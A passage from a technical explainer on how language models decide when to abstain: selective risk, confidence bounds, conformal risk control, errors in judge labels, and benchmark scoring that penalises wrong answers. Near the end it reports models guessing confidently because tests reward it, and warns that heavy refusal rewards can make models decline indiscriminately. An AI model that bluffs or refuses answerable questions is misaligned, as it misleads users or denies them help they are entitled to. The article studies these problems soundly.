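which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. This is Chow's rule from 1970 with the costs written out, since Chow's constant corresponds to $1 - t$ here.

The ten-answer example, R R R W R R W R W W, shows how the best threshold depends on the penalty for errors. If each error loses 3 points, the system does best by giving only the first three answers, which scores 3, while answering everything scores −6. If each error loses 1 point, it does best by giving the first six or eight answers, which scores 4. If errors carry no penalty, withholding answers can't raise the score.

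Unlike a penalty per error, a limit on selective risk applies to the average of all the answers given, so very safe answers let the system also give doubtful ones that aren't worth giving on their own. In the example, a limit of 25% allows eight answers, six right and two wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per error, these earn 0 in total, the same as answering nothing. In general, an error rate of exactly $1-t$ earns zero on average under the matching penalty. An operator who can quantify the harm from an error should therefore set a penalty, while one who has promised customers a certain error rate needs a limit.

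Both rules require labelled answers in practice, because most uncertainty scores are not probabilities. No one can tell from a perplexity of 1.28 alone whether the answer has a 75% chance of being right.

### Risk control, step by step

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to keep selective risk within a limit. The evaluator sets aside some calibration questions, has the model answer them, computes the uncertainty scores and labels every answer right or wrong. The evaluator also fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each threshold, the evaluator then counts the $n$ answers that would pass it and the $k$ of those that are wrong.

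The observed rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method replaces it with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true risk exceeds with a probability of at most $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound takes more computation but is usually tighter. It is the error rate at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ answers equals $\gamma$. The evaluator then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is at or below the target.

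Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 calibration questions, five thresholds and a target of 10%, and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Dividing that 5% equally among the five bounds gives each one $\gamma = 1\%$.

| Answers given | Wrong | Observed risk | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
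| 800 | 72 | 9.0% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | 19.8% | 17.8% |

Choosing the threshold by observed risk gives 80% coverage, but the Clopper–Pearson bounds allow only 60%. With Hoeffding bounds, no threshold passes, and the method returns the result that the target is unattainable.

The 5% must be divided among the thresholds because every extra threshold is another chance to find a low error rate by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this division and requires the list of thresholds to be fixed in advance. But their published algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and gives each bound the full 5%, so the proof doesn't cover it. Badshah and colleagues' selective judge has a similar gap. They prove the guarantee for a fixed pair of thresholds but then search over many pairs. They report a corrected, more cautious version separately.

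### Targets that no threshold can meet

A strict risk target can be unreachable no matter how many calibration questions are used. If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, then even with a perfect score it has to abstain on a third of all questions to bring the risk down to 10%. Out of every hundred questions, it can answer the 60 it gets right and only six or seven of the rest. With real scores it has to abstain on more, and with some it cannot reach the target at all.

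*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tested this with targets between 5% and 30%. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not reduce Ministral 8B's risk to 15% at any useful coverage. When the researchers tuned the threshold to a strict target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. They chose thresholds by the observed error rate, without a confidence bound. A bound would have shown that the threshold might miss the target, but it would not have improved the score.

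Confident errors are the main reason a score with a high AUROC can fail to reach a low risk. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and 12% of these are wrong. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the strictest threshold that accepts any answers has a risk of 12%. The AUROC may still be high, because it also depends on how well the score ranks all the other answers.

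To fix this, the researchers combined the entropy score with a correctness probe in a small logistic regression. The probe gave different values to answers tied at zero entropy. Its rank correlation with semantic entropy on TriviaQA was only 0.34 to 0.54, so it added information. The combination lowered the risk floor and usually brought the error rate closer to the target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where the combination did not reliably help. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. With the probe, the system also needs labels both to train the score and to set the threshold.

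### On average, or with high probability

A guarantee of "at most 10% errors" can be strong or weak. If 100 hospitals each draw their own calibration questions and set their own thresholds, then under Dong and Shinnou's guarantee with a 5% chance of failure, we would expect no more than about five of them to have a true risk above 10%. A guarantee on average only limits the mean risk over all possible calibration sets to 10%, so many of the hospitals may be above 10% if the others are far enough below it.

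Conformal risk control is the standard method for a guarantee on average. With $n$ calibration questions and a target $\alpha$, it chooses the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong answers the system would give. With 254 calibration questions and a target of 10%, it may give 24 wrong answers. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the answer to the next question is wrong.

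This risk is a share of all questions, like the generalised risk behind AUGRC. If a system answers half of the questions and gives a wrong answer to 10% of all of them, one in five of its answers is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the share of wrong answers among those given is more useful, since a user can see whether the system answered. They derive a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right, but one step treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy, so the bound may not hold if the two differ. On average over six datasets, 75% of the answers their method gave were right.

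Selective risk is harder to control because letting through another right answer lowers it, while another wrong answer raises it. The standard proof of conformal risk control relies on the fact that letting more answers through never reduces the number of wrong ones. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that this proof doesn't apply to selective risk, because selective risk can fall as more answers are let through.

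Choosing the most permissive threshold at which the observed selective risk, with a small correction, is within the target can fail to keep the true risk within it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which all the questions come independently from the same source. The observed risk rises and falls along the ranking, and at the last point where it is below the limit, it is often there by chance. The paper's method starts from a stricter threshold that has been shown to be safe on separate labelled questions, and accepts only a limited number of additional answers beyond it.

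Lin and Dong instead require the observed risk to meet the limit at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. With a limit of 15%, their system answered 46.2% of the questions on CoQA, with an error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% on a medical multiple-choice set, with an error rate of 13.8%. That is about 6 and 7 percentage points more coverage, respectively, than a Hoeffding bound allowed, but the guarantee is only asymptotic. It becomes exact as the calibration set grows without limit, and gives no definite bound for a set of 500 questions.

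### When new questions are different

All of these guarantees assume that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of the combined questions is equally likely. The model, its decoding procedure and the uncertainty score must also stay the same. The guarantee for a threshold set on trivia does not extend to medical questions, and a threshold set in January may fail in June, when users ask about newer events or the provider has updated the model. Detecting the failure requires fresh correctness labels, because the system would keep answering as before.

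*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) avoids the assumption by adjusting the threshold after every question. The system receives a thumbs up or thumbs down for each answer it gives. That feedback applies to every threshold that would have allowed the answer, so the system learns about many thresholds at once. After an abstention, it learns only that stricter thresholds would also have abstained.

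The number of errors beyond the target provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, the bound on excess errors is ten times as large, so the bound per question is a tenth as large. Early on, the error rate can be far above the target. The feedback can also be wrong, like any other correctness label, and a user who gives a thumbs up to a convincing falsehood makes the threshold more permissive.

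### A guarantee about labels

The proofs guarantee a limit on the rate of answers labelled wrong, whether a person or an automated judge labels them. Suppose a judge marks half of the wrong answers correct and makes no other mistakes. If the system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, the judge marks only 50 wrong. The system then meets a 5% limit on judged errors, although its real error rate is 10%. A larger calibration set would make the estimate of the judged error rate more precise but would not correct the judge's mistakes.

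An overly strict judge makes the risk look higher than it is. If it marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, the judged risk is about 5% even when every answer is correct. No threshold can then meet a 5% risk target with a confidence bound, so even a system that makes no errors would have to abstain on every question.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can recover the real risk from the judged risk, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on answers below the threshold, where the model is most confident. If the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the model, it will accept a larger share of the wrong answers below the threshold than above it, and a specificity measured on all answers will be too high.

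In their experiments, Badshah and colleagues took the labels for the guarantee from exact match, token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, or a small judge. The guarantee is therefore that the selective judge will seldom disagree with the method that produced the labels. Under exact match, accepting a correct answer written as a full sentence counts as an error.

### How the check sets the certified risk

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this problem for models that translate questions into SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The common correctness check runs the model's query and a reference query on the benchmark's example database, and accepts the answer if the results match. This is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can happen to return the same table. A stricter check requires the results to match on a suite of databases,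 with 24 to 59 artificial ones for each database design.

Four specialised models answered 508 questions, with 50 sampled queries per question. The system grouped queries that returned the same result, answered with a query from the largest group, and used that group's share of the samples as its confidence score. The researchers used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold on half of the questions, with a target risk of 10%, and measured the risk on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits. The risk was close to the 10% target under the example database's labels, but under the suite's labels the same answers had a risk of 13% for one model and 18% to 20% for the other three.

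Two SQL experts then judged every distinct answer from one run of two of the models, without seeing the results of either check. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases.

| Source of the labels | Risk for XiYan-32B | Risk for Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Example database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

These are shares of all questions, so the share of wrong answers among those given was higher still.

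The stricter check understated the experts' figure for one model and overstated it for the other, so its strictness does not make it the safe choice. The experts judged wrong only about 37% of the answers that the suite rejected, and 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Many of the reference queries are at fault. One searches for a student called "timmothy" in a database that stores the name as "Timmothy", so it finds nobody, and a model that returns the student's phone number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query, with an interval from 12% to 23%.

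Using the suite both to group the queries and to label them lowered the expert-judged risk by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The expert figures come from two models and one family of questions, and the researchers had to choose how to handle questions the experts found unclear. The real risk was 6 to 12 points above the reported risk under all nine ways they tried of combining the expert labels.

The choice of check also changed how good the scores looked. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping-based score, AUROC was higher when the databases used for grouping also supplied the labels, an unusually clear case of mutual bias. Grouping on the suite improved AUROC by 8.3 points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 for Kwai-32B when the suite supplied the labels, but by 1.5 and 7.0 points when experts did. The 1.5-point improvement could be due to chance.

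### Thresholds compared with models trained to decline

Training can also teach a model to abstain. In TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method from 2026, the model receives a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed $r$ for declining. A model that maximised its reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded $(1+r)/2$. This threshold is 25% for $r = -0.5$, 50% for $r = 0$ and 75% for $r = 0.5$, so a higher $r$ should make the model more cautious.

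Zhang and colleagues trained all three and found hardly any difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions, and in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In a separate series with the same model, declining was penalized as heavily as an error at $r = -1$, and the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at $r = -0.9$, and raising the reward further changed little. A developer can't count on making a model more cautious by raising this reward, but can change a threshold in seconds.

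A model with a fixed coverage is also hard to compare with other systems. A model that answers 5% of the questions with 1% errors isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with 10% errors, because the second might do as well on its own most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the competing system's threshold so that it answered as many questions as the trained model. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over three models and three datasets.

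| Model trained to decline | Its own risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Model trained only for accuracy, threshold on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, $r = 0$ | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

(R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that end in a statement of whether it is sure. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for declining during training.)

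TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model by more than 4 points, but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and on 84.6% of those that semantic entropy would have withheld. TruthRL had learned to answer more accurately. It turned more wrong answers right than right answers wrong, for a net gain of about 5% of the questions it answered.

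If the advantage comes entirely from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a threshold should do as well. Using a probe, this method had 1.5 points less risk than TruthRL on average across TruthRL's three settings, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was ahead by 5 points on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, but TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on the other two models.

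The answers were marked by gpt-oss-20b, a strict judge. At each of the three training stages, it marked 8 or 9 correct answers as wrong per 100 outputs, so its strictness probably raises all the risks by similar amounts. But samples of 100 are too small to rule out a difference of one or two points, which is about the size of the advantage over TruthRL. The gaps to R-Tuning and UCPO are much larger, so judge error is less likely to explain them.

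Accuracy training also weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe refitted after the training held up much better. Anyone who trains a model further should therefore expect to refit the score as well as the threshold. Adding a threshold to a model that already declines by itself can only make it answer less often.

### What benchmarks pay for "I don't know"

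Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, so the best strategy is never to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Developers who use such results to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses better.

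Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the existing benchmarks, because a new hallucination test would do little while the old ones still dominate the leaderboards. In an example of their proposal from United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, the test instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, since a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the scoring rule with $t = 0.75$. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, says in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the required confidence could vary with the context.

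The blogger russabbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, objects that this account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements, and so has not found the source of hallucinations. This objection concerns where false statements come from and does not affect the arithmetic of scoring. The paper's claim about tests is also fairly modest. OpenAI writes in its own *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

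A more practical worry is that models may learn the wrong behaviour from the new incentives. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding refusals too much can make a model decline indiscriminately, and that models may overfit to the few benchmarks that reward abstention. The TruthRL results add to this worry, because three quite different penalties for wrong answers produced nearly the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also cite work that found it hard to make a trained model answer more or less often by prompting it. A test that states the penalty would at least show whether a model can adjust to it. On this evidence, models need a better scoring rule to abstain sensibly, but it probably won't be enough.

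Some benchmarks already penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs it independently of the models' developers. The main index, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

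Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fifth.

Results improved quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of all questions right. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. This rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. By June, the lowest listed rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, along with many that it can, so the hallucination rate means little without the accuracy.

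In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so results from after the change cannot be compared with earlier ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions during training.

Marking errors count double in an index of this kind. If the correctness function marks a right answer wrong, the model loses the point it earned and loses another as the penalty for an error. A model that answers 57% of questions correctly would lose almost 6 points on the index if the function marked one in twenty of those answers wrong.

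The ranking of models also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one model gets 57% of questions right and 20% wrong, another gets 40% right and 8% wrong, and both abstain on the rest. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the first model leads by 37 to 32. If it loses 3 points, the first model scores −3 and the second 16. The penalty used to compare models should therefore reflect how serious errors are in the intended use.

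*SimpleQA Verified*, on which a judge marks the answers, also penalizes wrong answers, though only implicitly. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. This equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. One more attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, which scores 34.9%, that threshold is about 17%.
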